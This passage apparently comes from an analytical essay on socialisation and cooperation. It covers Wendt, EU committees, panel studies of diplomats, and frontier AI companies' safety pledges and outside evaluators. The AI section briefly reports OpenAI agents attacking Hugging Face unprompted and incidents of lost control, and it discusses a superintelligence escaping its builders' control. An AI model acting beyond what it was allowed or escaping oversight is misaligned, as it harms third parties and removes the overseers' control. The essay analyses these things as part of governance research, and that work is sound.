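The third stage was a change in practice. Gorbachev withdrew from Afghanistan and Eastern Europe and cut Soviet forces without insisting on equal Western cuts. Wendt calls part of this "altercasting", treating others as if they already had the role one wants them to take. If Gorbachev treated Western governments as partners and removed their excuse for distrusting him, they might begin to see themselves as partners too.

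In the last stage, the other side has to reward these moves, or the state that made them gets the payoff of a lone cooperator and soon gives up. If the other side does reward them, both can go on rewarding each other until each identifies its own security with the other's. Wendt notes that this closely resembles the usual account of reciprocity, but in his version one side acts from the start as if the two were already playing a new game.

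Wendt can use the third stage to answer part of Copeland's objection. A government can easily make a friendly speech that it does not mean, but giving up a position in Eastern Europe is a major sacrifice even if the offer is a trick. Mearsheimer pointed out, however, that Soviet nuclear weapons made the policy fairly safe. The Soviet Union could give up tanks and territory without risking the kind of loss that requires 99 per cent confidence. Wendt agreed, but replied that another leader might have responded to the same decline more aggressively.

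Wendt may well be right that it mattered who was in charge, but it does not follow that the Soviet Union had come to want different things. The ideas Gorbachev gave up were beliefs about the world, namely that conflict with capitalism was inevitable and that Soviet conduct had not helped to cause it. A leader who wanted only a secure and solvent Soviet Union would have had good reason to make the same cuts once he stopped believing them. Wendt was also unsure whether New Thinking was a conscious policy, and interpreted it only "as if" it followed his four stages.

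In Wendt's account, a collective identity would have come only after years of mutual reward. Those years had hardly begun when he published the article in the spring of 1992, a few months after the Soviet Union dissolved. Russia and the Western powers later became adversaries again. Wendt could say that the West had rewarded Gorbachev and his successors too little, or that the friendly years were too few for new interests to take hold. A realist could say that neither side had ever wanted anything except its own security.

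## What international institutions have done to their members

The diplomats and civil servants who represent a state can want something for its own sake, though it may be unclear whether the state itself can. International institutions bring these people together for years, so if cooperation changes what people want, the change should show in them. Researchers can look for it by interviewing them, surveying them and counting their votes.

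### Three reasons to follow a rule

In *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe*, the introduction to a collection of studies on how institutions affect their members, Checkel (2005) named three mechanisms by which an institution can bring people to follow its norms: strategic calculation, role playing and normative suasion. He defined socialisation as inducting people into a community's norms and rules, and considered it successful when they keep complying because they have internalised those norms.

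Suppose an ambassador gives up a demand that her government had told her to make. Any of the three mechanisms could be the reason.

| Mechanism | Why she gives up the demand | What an observer might see | When she would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic calculation | She expects a favour, a better reputation or some other reward | She counts votes first, and gives way more often when she needs the others' help | When giving way no longer pays |
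| Role playing | Ambassadors on this committee drop demands that convince nobody | She follows the committee's unwritten rules without weighing each case, and newcomers copy her | When she moves to a post with other rules |
| Normative suasion | The others convinced her that the demand was unfair | She urges her own government to accept their argument, at some risk to her career | When someone convinces her otherwise |

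Only role playing and normative suasion involve internalisation. Role playing resembles what Kelman called identification, and the ambassador may follow her role out of habit, without wanting anything new. Normative suasion does not always change interests either. If her colleagues convince her that the demand would harm her own country's citizens, she has learned more about how to serve those citizens. Her interests change only if she comes to care about something new, such as fair treatment for citizens of the other countries.

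### The ambassadors' committee in Brussels

Each member government of the European Union keeps an ambassador and a deputy in Brussels. These diplomats meet every week in the Committee of Permanent Representatives, or COREPER, to prepare decisions for their ministers, who approve many of them without discussion. *The Janus Face of Brussels* (Lewis 2005) draws on 118 interviews that Lewis conducted with COREPER members and the officials around them, in four rounds between 1996 and 2003.

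The committee is a promising place to look for socialisation. Its members stay for five years on average, deal with almost every area of policy and meet behind closed doors, where even experts from their own capitals may not join them. They also share unwritten rules: they seldom push for a vote, even when a majority would be enough, and they are expected to withdraw a request if they cannot persuade the others it is justified. One German ambassador joked that people at home called him the *ständiger Verräter* (permanent traitor) instead of the *ständiger Vertreter* (permanent representative).

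Lewis tested how far these rules went by reconstructing the negotiations over a 1994 law. The Maastricht Treaty had promised EU citizens the right to vote and stand in local elections wherever in the EU they lived, and governments had until the end of that year to agree on the details. The subject was unpopular, most countries had to change their constitutions, and any government could veto the result. Nearly half the ambassadors began with instructions to seek special treatment.

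The law gave local voting rights to about 5.3 million people living in member states other than their own. Luxembourg got an exemption because citizens of other member states made up almost 30 per cent of its potential electorate, which the other members accepted was a real difficulty. The exemption covered only countries where the share was above 20 per cent, which meant Luxembourg alone. Denmark already let foreigners vote after three years' residence and wanted to keep the waiting period. The other ambassadors objected that this would treat citizens unequally, since Danes did not have to wait, and Denmark gave way without much of a struggle. France, Greece and Austria also wanted exemptions. Any of these three or Denmark could have threatened a veto, but none did.

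Lewis argues that ordinary bargaining would have produced a weak law full of exemptions, or no law at all. He takes the ambassadors' restraint as evidence that they had internalised the committee's standards. But he also says the case does not disprove a rationalist reading, and a good deal of his own material supports one.

An ambassador who serves for five years attends about two hundred weekly meetings. If she can expect another hundred, the chance of a next meeting (δ) is about 0.99, so even a selfish ambassador has a strong reason to protect her reputation. Lewis's interviewees told him that a colleague who drops an objection can expect the favour back later. Some governments had also instructed their ambassadors to settle the matter in the committee and keep it out of the newspapers, which suggests that these governments wanted an agreement more than they wanted their exemptions. Ambassadors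 also sometimes make demands they do not mean, and they sacrifice nothing by dropping them. One explained that he sometimes presented an argument he knew to be hopeless because his finance minister needed to show people at home that someone had fought for it.

The ambassadors' dealings with their own capitals are more revealing. When one ambassador has impossible instructions, the others may help by exaggerating their anger, so that he can report fierce opposition and ask for new instructions. One ambassador called this showing the capital "a black eye". This cooperation suggests that ambassadors want agreements for reasons their governments do not fully share. But the reason may be professional pride, or the wish to be good at a job that consists of finding solutions.

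Lewis tried to find out whether the committee had made them this way. He asked ambassadors how they had behaved at first, included people from countries that had just joined, and interviewed some people twice. Newcomers described similar changes. One deputy recalled seeing his colleagues as opponents when he arrived. But he may have changed his mind because he learned that they would reciprocate, which is a new belief about them rather than a change in what he wanted. A sharper test would compare ambassadors who are about to retire with those who have years left to serve. If the retiring ones are just as restrained when nobody can return the favor or hold their conduct against their successors, reciprocity cannot be the explanation.

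### Diplomats with less to gain

The European Union can offer its members a great deal, so it is hard to rule out strategic calculation. Alastair Iain Johnston's *Social States*, a 2008 book on China's diplomacy between 1980 and 2000, includes a study of the ASEAN Regional Forum, where Asian and Pacific governments discuss security. The forum, by contrast, has almost no power to reward or punish anyone. Johnston argued that Chinese officials who worked with it distrusted such talks at first but later defended them within their own government.

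China signed the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996 even though it restricted China's own weapons programme. Johnston thought the government signed partly because it did not want to look like the country that had spoiled the agreement. This motive counts as strategic calculation, because a government that has always wanted a good reputation can give up weapons tests to protect it without changing what it wants.

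The officials who came to defend the forum are better evidence of persuasion, but a diplomat whose career depends on a forum has a reason to tell his superiors that it matters, even if he privately thinks the talks are useless.

### People who were favourable before they came

The European Commission, the EU's executive, should be one of the easiest places to find socialisation, because its staff work for Europe rather than for their governments. Liesbet Hooghe surveyed its senior officials in 1996 and 2002. In her contribution to Checkel's collection, she reported that they tended to support supranational norms, but more because of earlier experience in their own countries than because of their time in the Commission. Checkel (2004), in *Social Mechanisms and the Quality of Cooperation*, had already concluded from a growing body of research that officials seldom "go native" in EU institutions.

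Pollack (1998), in *Constructivism, Social Psychology, and Elite Attitude Change*, warned constructivists that they were repeating earlier research. From the 1950s to the early 1980s, researchers inspired by Kelman, Haas and others had surveyed delegates and officials at the United Nations and in European institutions, expecting them to become more favourable to international cooperation. Almost all the studies that measured knowledge found that people learned more about the organisation or became more realistic about it. The results on support for the organisations were weak and contradictory.

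Most of these studies compared people who had served in an institution with people who had not. This comparison can mislead because people who already favour an institution are more likely to volunteer for it. Henry Kerr's 1973 study of the European Parliament shows how much this can matter. At the time, national parliaments sent some of their own legislators to serve in the European Parliament. Kerr interviewed 53 of these members, from France and Germany, and 73 legislators who had never sat in an international assembly. Outside the Gaullist party, the members were considerably more favourable to political union than the other legislators.

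Kerr then asked the European members whether they had volunteered or their parties had picked them, and asked the other legislators whether they would like to go. Accounting for these answers removed nearly all the difference in views between the two groups. Members who had volunteered held almost the same views as legislators who wanted to go but had not been, and members picked by their parties held almost the same views as legislators who did not want to go.

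Matthew Bonham had found something similar among Scandinavian legislators three years earlier. Of those who sat in the assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, 72 per cent said they had been chosen because they were interested in Europe. Only 11 per cent of the legislators he asked thought international experience had changed their outlook.

Length of service is also an unreliable measure of socialisation, because people who dislike an institution tend to leave it. Suppose 100 officials arrive, half in favour of integration and half against. If 25 of the opponents resign in the first few years, two-thirds of the remaining officials are in favour, even though nobody has changed their mind. Caring owners came to outnumber egoists in the harbour in the same way.

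### Measuring the same people twice

A panel study avoids much of the problem by measuring the same people before and after they serve. Suppose delegates to the UN score 70 on a scale of support for it when they return, and colleagues who stayed at home score 58. If the delegates already scored 68 before they left, serving explains at most 2 points of the 12-point gap. If the colleagues' scores also rose by 2 points over the same period, perhaps because of some event in the news, serving may have had no effect.

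Frederick Gareau came close to this design in the 1970s. He compared the voting records of 38 members of the US Congress before and after they served as delegates to the UN General Assembly, and compared both with the records of colleagues who never went. The delegates scored 10 to 15 points higher than their colleagues on support for the UN, both before and after they served. Overall, the delegates' scores fell slightly after their service. Scores rose by an average of 6 points among those who served before 1960 and fell by an average of 5.8 among those who served later, when many new states had joined the General Assembly and American delegates were often outvoted and attacked.

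Results from other panels differed, even for the same people. Robert Riggs studied speeches by 43 members of Congress who had been UN delegates. In the year after they returned, the members mentioned the UN more often, and most spoke of it more favourably. But over a longer period, a majority became less supportive in their votes. Their enthusiasm may have faded, or party and constituents may have decided their votes regardless of how they felt.

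In several studies, sceptics became more favourable and enthusiasts less so. Experience may well moderate people's views, but some of this shift would happen without it, because someone whose first score is extreme partly by chance will probably score closer to the average the second time. Comparing these participants with a group that stayed at home would show how much of the shift was chance.

Even a panel with such a group leaves some doubts. People who volunteer may be easier to influence than people who do not, so the result may not apply to an official who is sent against her will. Enthusiasts may also have little room to become more enthusiastic. Pollack raises this possibility about William Pendergast's 1970s interviews with 24 French and Italian officials at the permanent representations in Brussels, the offices that Lewis studied two decades later. Eighty per cent said that their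 support for integration had not changed, possibly because they were already convinced supporters when they arrived. The rest split equally between those who had become more supportive and those who had become less so.

Pendergast and Lewis asked about different things, so their results are compatible. An ambassador can lose faith in a united Europe and still think it wrong to force a colleague into a vote. Pollack accepts that constructivists care less about whether officials like an institution than about whether its norms shape what they want. But he argues that if membership remade states, some change should be visible in the people who run them, and that decades of surveys had found very little.

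The surveys did find that officials' attitudes reflected their jobs. American agricultural officials responsible for promoting exports were unusually hostile to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, because they saw it as helping foreign farmers compete. A study of American and Norwegian officials and legislators found that those with more experience of the UN were less willing to transfer national powers to it. According to another study, permanent representatives to the UN still cared most about their reputation with their own governments.

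### When votes move together

David Bearce and Stacy Bondanella looked for socialisation in states as a whole. In a 2007 study, they compared how similarly pairs of states voted in the UN General Assembly with how many international organisations both belonged to. Pairs with more shared memberships later voted more alike. This pattern held only for organisations with a developed structure, such as regular meetings and a permanent staff, and was weaker for great powers. Bearce and Bondanella took similar votes as a sign of similar interests and concluded that institutions had made their members' interests more alike over time.

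Socialisation would produce this pattern over time, and the information that institutions supply in the short run is hard to reconcile with it. But votes can converge without any change in interests. Suppose two governments hold fixed positions of 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each votes yes if its position is above a resolution's dividing point and no if it is below, so the two disagree only when the dividing point falls between them. If that happens on half the resolutions in one year and a tenth of them ten years later, the change in agenda alone raises their rate of agreement from 50 to 90 per cent.

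In a 2017 article, Michael Bailey, Anton Strezhnev and Erik Voeten criticised vote-similarity scores for not separating changes in the UN's agenda from changes in states' positions. They proposed estimating each state's position separately, using resolutions that come up again in the same words to distinguish the two kinds of change. This method accounts for the agenda, but it still infers positions from votes, and a government may vote for something it does not want because, for example, it needs a loan from another government. Members of the European Union negotiate common positions before many UN votes, so a member may give way on one resolution to get support on another.

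States also choose which organisations to join. Two governments whose views have begun to converge may both join a trade body, and their votes may then keep converging for the same reasons that led them to join. Like a panel study of officials, comparing the same pair before and after they share a membership rules out lasting similarities, such as a common language, as the explanation, but it does not rule out a recent change that led both to join. If both had recently become democracies, for example, democracy could explain both the membership and the votes.

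### Persuasion or a better offer

Checkel expected persuasion to work only under certain conditions. In *Why Comply?*, Checkel (2001) looked for those conditions by comparing how Germany and Ukraine responded to the same new norms. The Council of Europe was promoting wider rights for minorities and immigrants. Its 1963 treaty had aimed to prevent dual citizenship, but a new convention in 1997 took a neutral view, which its drafters hoped would make governments more open to dual citizenship (Checkel, 1999, *International Institutions and Socialization*). Pressure and calculation explained more of the response in Germany, which had a long legal tradition and many organised interests. In newly independent Ukraine, power was more centralised and many officials were new to their work, and persuasion explained more.

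The contrast fits Checkel's view that people are easier to persuade when they face an unfamiliar problem and have few settled beliefs about it. Moravcsik replied that a calculating official would behave the same way, because someone new to a problem has the most to gain from information, and someone with little experience has the least reason to doubt what she hears. He offered a rationalist explanation for each of Checkel's five conditions. For example, Checkel expected persuasion to work better in private, as it seems to in the Brussels committee. But private meetings also make bargains easier, because negotiators do not have to look tough for an audience at home.

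Checkel hoped to separate the explanations by tracing decisions through repeated interviews and private documents, to see whether officials had sincerely changed their minds or were being manipulated. Moravcsik thought this was the wrong contrast, since a person can sincerely change her mind about a policy because she has learned that it suits her interests. If an honest Ukrainian official said that the Council's experts had convinced her to protect minorities, an interviewer would still have to ask whether she now cared about minorities or had learned that protecting them would keep the country stable.

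Schimmelfennig (2005) argues in *Strategic Calculation and International Socialization* that Central and Eastern European countries that had violated liberal norms complied over the long run only where they stood to gain membership of the European Union and NATO. If he is right, their compliance should have become less secure after they joined, because neither organisation could offer membership again. Hungary joined the Union in 2004, and after 2010 its government weakened the independence of its courts and press. Other new members largely kept to the norms. That may be because they had internalised them, but the Union could still withhold money and voters could punish a government that broke the norms.

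### Western Europe without the Soviet threat

Wendt's 1992 test was whether the West European states would keep their common institutions without the Soviet threat, even at some disadvantage to themselves. They kept them and built more. In February 1992 the twelve members of the European Community signed the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union, and eleven countries adopted a common currency in 1999. By 2013 the Union had 28 members. NATO, which was founded to resist the Soviet Union, grew from 16 members to 32. Neorealists who had expected the allies to drift apart were wrong, at least for the next three decades.

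But egoists would have kept these institutions too, because the institutions still served their members. A Belgian factory owner who sold to France in 1990 still wanted to do so after the Soviet Union collapsed. The American security guarantee cost Europeans much less than replacing it would have. Members mostly did not face the disadvantage that Wendt's test requires.

In *Institutionalized Disagreement*, a 2002 exchange of letters, Robert Jervis, Henry Nau and Randall Schweller disagreed about what had held the West together. Schweller, as Nau quotes him, thought the institutions lasted because the industrial democracies were already at peace, shared goals and trusted the United States not to attack them. Jervis argued that institutions had helped create those conditions. He wrote that an observer who looks only at the moment of decision misses how institutions had made some choices attractive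 and others impossible in earlier years.

Several of Jervis's examples show how institutions can have lasting effects without changing what anyone wants for its own sake. West Germany never built nuclear weapons, partly because NATO met its needs for security and status, and so a united Germany had none when the Cold War ended. Lower tariffs increased trade, and as more firms came to depend on it, they lobbied for further cuts. Ministries became used to consulting their allies. Jervis thought slow changes in what people desired were perhaps the most important effect, especially within Europe, but conceded that they are hard to trace. He also noted that François Mitterrand and Margaret Thatcher had opposed German unification. After four decades of partnership with Germany, the leaders of France and Britain still feared what it might do with more power.

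Britain's departure from the European Union in January 2020, after 47 years of membership, is the clearest failure of Wendt's stronger prediction. Cooperation had not given most of its voters a European identity strong enough to keep them in, and 52 per cent chose to leave in the 2016 referendum. But the vote is also hard for the other side to explain. Most economists had warned that leaving would make the country poorer, and many Leave voters said they cared more about self-government. They accepted a risk to their incomes for the sake of their identity, which is how Wendt says identities work, although theirs was national rather than European.

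Lewis's research may help explain how this could happen. He quotes officials, including David Bostock, a former British deputy on the committee, on the ambassadors' "dual loyalty" to their own country and to reaching agreement. Lewis thinks the committee could socialise its members because it shielded them from politics at home. But this also meant that nobody else shared the experience. A few dozen British diplomats spent years learning to see the other governments' problems as partly their own, while millions of voters learned about the Union mainly from newspapers and politicians.

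Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 brought the threat back. The Union's members imposed sanctions, paid for weapons, took in millions of refugees and gave up most of the Russian gas they had relied on, which made energy much more expensive. Constructivists can point out that even distant governments, such as Portugal's, accepted these burdens. But the countries closest to Russia generally gave the largest share of their national income, as they would if each cared mainly about its own safety. Distant governments also had a selfish reason to contribute, since they will need the eastern members' votes on other matters.

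Finland and Sweden are harder for constructivists to explain. Both had cooperated closely with NATO members inside the European Union since 1995, but neither applied to join NATO until 2022, when they applied together within three months of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Their governments and most of their voters changed their minds about what would keep them safe, and they could have done so without caring any more about Estonia or Poland than they had the year before.

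The Union's members had faced a different test in 2015, when more than a million refugees and migrants reached Europe, most of them through Greece and Italy. The governments had no common enemy to unite them, and helping Greece and Italy meant accepting people whom many voters did not want. A majority of governments agreed to share out up to 160,000 asylum seekers. Hungary, Poland and the Czech Republic refused to take their share, and over the next two years the others relocated only about 35,000. Germany admitted several hundred thousand people on its own, but its government mostly justified this by its duty to the refugees rather than to other members.

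## Whether AI developers are coming to share interests or only matching each other's moves

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI are among the few companies that build the most capable AI models, called frontier models. They compete for the same customers and researchers, and each soon finds out when another has released something better. Since 2023 they have made safety promises, some jointly and some alone. Many of these promises resemble Marit and Jon's catch limit. A company that spends two months testing a model falls behind one that releases immediately, yet all of them could suffer if nobody tested.

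### Whose interests are in question

A company's executives, staff and investors can want different things. For example, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks her to tell the companies she turned down. After a few recruits do this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and attributes it to "market-like forces".

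The executives who copy the practice may only want to hire good engineers, and the engineers wanted it before anyone copied it. So the companies can behave better without anyone's interests changing. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, suggests in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a candidate may praise the practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much recruits care about it.

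In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of competing AI companies signed the same letter. This suggests that they may see themselves as members of one profession as well as employees of rival firms. But people who worry about AI often look for jobs at these companies, so they may have held their views before joining, as Kerr found with the legislators who volunteered for the European Parliament. The letter is also weak evidence of what their employers want.

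Investors may have less patience with delays. Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026. *Same Song, New Ticker*, in the newsletter Tech Trenches, reports that the company's prospectus warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit, but they still need shareholders' money to train models.

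A company can have interests, in roughly the sense that a state can, if its rules and decision-makers keep the same ranking of outcomes when particular people leave.

### Cooperation before 2026

In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that supports safety research and helps its members share what they learn about risks. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to say at what level they would consider a risk intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level.

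Selfish companies had good reasons to take part. An accident at one firm could bring strict regulation on all of them, and a company gave up little by warning the others about a new kind of misuse. Each company set its own thresholds, and nobody could fine it for moving them. A constructivist would point out that the companies had come to describe their duties in the same terms, and that newcomers learned to do the same. That is a shared norm, but a company can publish a framework for its reputation without having internalised the norm.

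OpenAI and Anthropic went further in the summer of 2025 and tested each other's models for dangerous behaviour. Each relaxed some of its models' usual safeguards so the other could see more, and both published their results in August. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's models helped with simulated misuse more readily than its own did. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models often refused to answer factual questions when they were unsure.

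Reciprocity explains most of this exercise. Each company gained an informed outside opinion, and either could have answered an unfair report with one of its own. Weeks before the results came out, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to its models for breaking the terms of use, though it said it would still allow access for safety testing. Like Mousa's footballers, the two companies could cooperate in one activity without trusting each other as much in other activities. But the researchers who ran the tests may have come to care about the joint work for its own sake, and nobody measured their attitudes before or after.

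### A promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures had not kept up with them, regardless of what anyone else did. In February 2026 it dropped that promise and made its restraint depend on its lead over rivals.

This is evidence that Anthropic had not internalised an unconditional rule, or that competitive pressure had overridden the rule. An egoist would make the same change, pausing when it had a comfortable lead and would lose little by pausing, and carrying on when rivals were close.

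But the change does not show that Anthropic cared only about itself, because a company that wanted above all to reduce the risk to everyone could have made it too. A pause by such a company delays the first dangerous model if the company is well ahead, but if it is level or behind, pausing may only give the lead to a less careful company. It could then decide to continue in order to protect the same people it had meant to protect by pausing. To tell this company from a self-interested one, an observer would need a case in which continuing was profitable but made the world less safe, and in which the company could not cite a careless rival as its reason.

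### The pledges of September 2026

Amodei called for a general slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). His plan had three steps. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of ongoing access employees have. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. He committed Anthropic to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did.

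Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. Both reasons were new beliefs about danger. In the November essay, he wrote that Anthropic's basic strategy "remains the same today" but that everything was happening faster. By his own account, then, he had learned something about how to reach the goals he already had.

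Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered that he agreed on the need to pace the frontier and that OpenAI would also adopt evaluators with the same kind of access. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India reported in *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down*. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, implied that the industry did not need to slow down. If years of dealing with one another had given these executives a common interest in restraint, their responses to the same month of warnings suggest that some held it much more strongly than others.

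Anthropic carried out much of its pledge within five weeks. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it announced that METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, had begun work inside the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic could demand narrow redactions but could not veto METR's findings, and METR could object to redactions in public. Other evaluators had weaker terms; SecureBio, which studies biological risks, needed approval to publish.

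In November, METR used its access to Anthropic to report that AI capabilities there were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and that most of the acceleration probably came from Anthropic's use of its own AI. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A company interested only in appearances would hardly have welcomed METR's findings, though it might have accepted their publication to gain credibility.

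OpenAI announced a more limited version on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It signed agreements with four research groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo would work inside the company for four months, and Transluce describes its role as a six-week pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI could often approve team members and choose which staff they spoke to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who runs an AI safety group, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work existed yet and that it expected to deepen these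 relationships.

Altman had promised to match Anthropic, but OpenAI's practice resembled Anthropic's more in name than in substance. This is roughly what we would expect from tit for tat if the companies were responding mainly to what outsiders could see, since most people would notice that both had "embedded" evaluators and few would compare the contracts. A kinder explanation is that negotiating access to trade secrets takes time. Reuters had reported that both companies at first sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish, and Anthropic relaxed its terms during the talks.

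OpenAI also had other reasons to act. California sued the company in November, citing 80 incidents in which the state said OpenAI had lost control of its systems, ITPro reports in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI tied the new programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September that includes independent assessments. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), noticed that OpenAI's announcement did not mention Altman's pledge. He thought the four groups were well chosen and was glad the work had begun, but he concluded that it did not fulfil the pledge.

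### Restraint that nobody matches or sees

The best evidence that a company had internalised a norm of caution would be an act of restraint that put it at a disadvantage, that no rival matched and that no outsider could see. The company could not expect reciprocity or praise for such an act. Several of Anthropic's actions in 2026 partly fit this description.

| What Anthropic did | What it gave up | A selfish reason to do it | What outsiders could check |
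|---|---|---|---|
| Held back its Mythos model from February to June | Much of a lead of several months, by Amodei's account | Avoiding blame for attacks that people carried out with it | That the release came late, but not how large the lead was |
| Gave METR access | Some secrecy, and control over bad news | The trust of governments and customers | METR's reports, apart from the redactions |
| Delayed training its next model by at least six weeks | Some progress on that model | Protecting valuable software from thieves | Neither the old starting date nor the new one |
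| Adopted a 14-day wait before using new models to improve later ones | Two weeks of faster research per model | Winning support for a law that would also bind rivals | Nothing, unless an evaluator reports on it |

Anthropic delayed the start of a model's training from November to January to protect the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour follows its developers' intentions). According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it had helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security issues. Mynavi News (2026) reported that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than a hundred others.

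Nobody outside Anthropic could have known about the delay when the company chose it, and no rival had agreed to wait too. But Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay to investors on 26 October, in the prospectus for its share sale. The delay was probably real, because a false statement in the prospectus would have been illegal. The stated reason was protection against theft, and a company that expects to earn billions from its model weights would guard them even if it cared about nobody else. Improvements in alignment would be better evidence of concern for others, although customers also prefer models that do what they ask.

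The 14-day wait gives a rough idea of how much Anthropic will sacrifice alone. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic committed to only 14, with the possibility of more later. It would apparently wait much longer if its rivals had to do the same. A player in an assurance game would behave this way, but so would an egoist that feared losing ground. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks even the direction of the offer hardly matters. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models might lead to dangerous capabilities, in which case the 14-day waits would add up to twelve weeks.

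Private lobbying can also reveal what a company wants. In October, journalists obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, it would have overridden state rules on reporting incidents and disclosing risks. A court could have halted a model only if it was about to cause over $1 billion of damage, or to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Six weeks later, Amodei argued in a public essay that states should be free to go further than federal law. Anthropic may have changed its mind after the criticism, since one of its policy staff had soon promised to revise the wording. But the private draft is better evidence than the essay of what the company valued for its own sake.

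Even conclusive evidence that Anthropic cared about safety for its own sake would not show that cooperation had made it care. Amodei says he was working on AI's risks by 2016, well before he helped found the company, and Anthropic may have recruited people who already agreed with him. A better test would be to follow a company whose leaders had once dismissed these risks, and see whether, after years of joint work, it held back when it could have raced ahead unnoticed. The researcher would also need to rule out the most obvious alternative, that the Hugging Face attack had frightened the company's leaders.

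### Why the repeated game may fit badly

Axelrod's account depends on a later round in which the injured party can retaliate. A race to build AI might not have one, because if a company got far enough ahead, particularly by using AI to improve its AI, its rivals might never catch up.

Suppose two companies face Marit and Jon's payoffs every year. If one races while the other holds back, the racer has a chance w of gaining a permanent lead, after which it earns 5 every year whatever the other does. Otherwise the other company retaliates and both earn 1 a year from then on. Grim trigger now sustains cooperation only if δ(1 − w) is at least 1/4. With a δ of 7/8, an egoist would race if w was above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. If a permanent lead was worth 20 a year instead of 5, an egoist would race if w was above about 15 per cent.

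Companies' beliefs about w matter even if they are wrong. If each company believes that the next model could decide the contest, years of good relations give it little reason to hold back unless its interests have changed. This belief also makes a broken promise hard to interpret. Anthropic's reversal in February might mean that it had never cared about pausing, or that it had come to think the contest would soon be decided.

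Rivals also see little of what the others do. They notice a release, but not a training run, a skipped test or a model used only internally. Evaluators could raise q, the chance that cheating is detected, by reporting what they find. That would help egoists cooperate, but it would also make it harder to tell whether they were egoists. Amodei presents evaluators as the step that makes any later promise verifiable, and this reason for wanting them doesn't assume that developers trust each other or share values.

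Competition law may also prevent companies from making the agreement they want. It generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict output, and an agreement to train models more slowly might count. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Companies could therefore share an interest in slowing down without doing so jointly. If a law imposed the 60-to-90-day wait and every company complied, their compliance would not show whether they wanted to wait.

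### Rivalry between states

Many people who favour a slowdown in the United States make an exception for China. The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* that Amodei has argued slowing down must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He also supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. A common rival may bring American companies together, as the Soviet Union did with Western European countries, but it also limits how far they will slow down.

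Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman give a rationalist account of this rivalry in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). They accept, for the sake of argument, that the first state to build superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly every mental task) would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states mainly want to survive. An adversary that saw such a project nearing completion might attack to stop it. The builders might also lose control of the system, and one strong enough to defeat a great power could destroy their own state. If they kept control, whoever commanded the project would gain enough power to end democracy at home.

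Katzke and Futerman conclude that a state should prefer mutual restraint to winning such a race, and should race only if it expects its rival to. They call this a trust dilemma, also known as the assurance game. On their account, governments need no new interests to cooperate, because a government that wants only to survive already has reason to stop. It needs to believe that the race is dangerous and that its rival will also hold back, and inspections could convince it of the second.

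Two steps in this argument are open to dispute. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), James Fearon doubts that AI would make a nuclear-armed state safe to attack, because he thinks the defender would have too many ways to hide or protect its weapons. If he is right, the contest would not end with one winner, and states would still have some reason to reciprocate. In the same volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe question whether inspectors could do their job. They think military and civilian AI systems are often identical, whereas Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to look quite different from civilian AI. Vaynman and Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, and they expect companies to join for commercial reasons.

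*The IAEA Solution* (2022), a preliminary draft by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, presents a more detailed model. They object that ordinary repeated games start afresh each round, whereas knowledge accumulates. In their model, two states do research over many periods. Some discoveries harm both states, and whichever state first builds a transformative AI gains at the other's expense. The leader can share some of its discoveries if the laggard agrees not to pursue dangerous ones.

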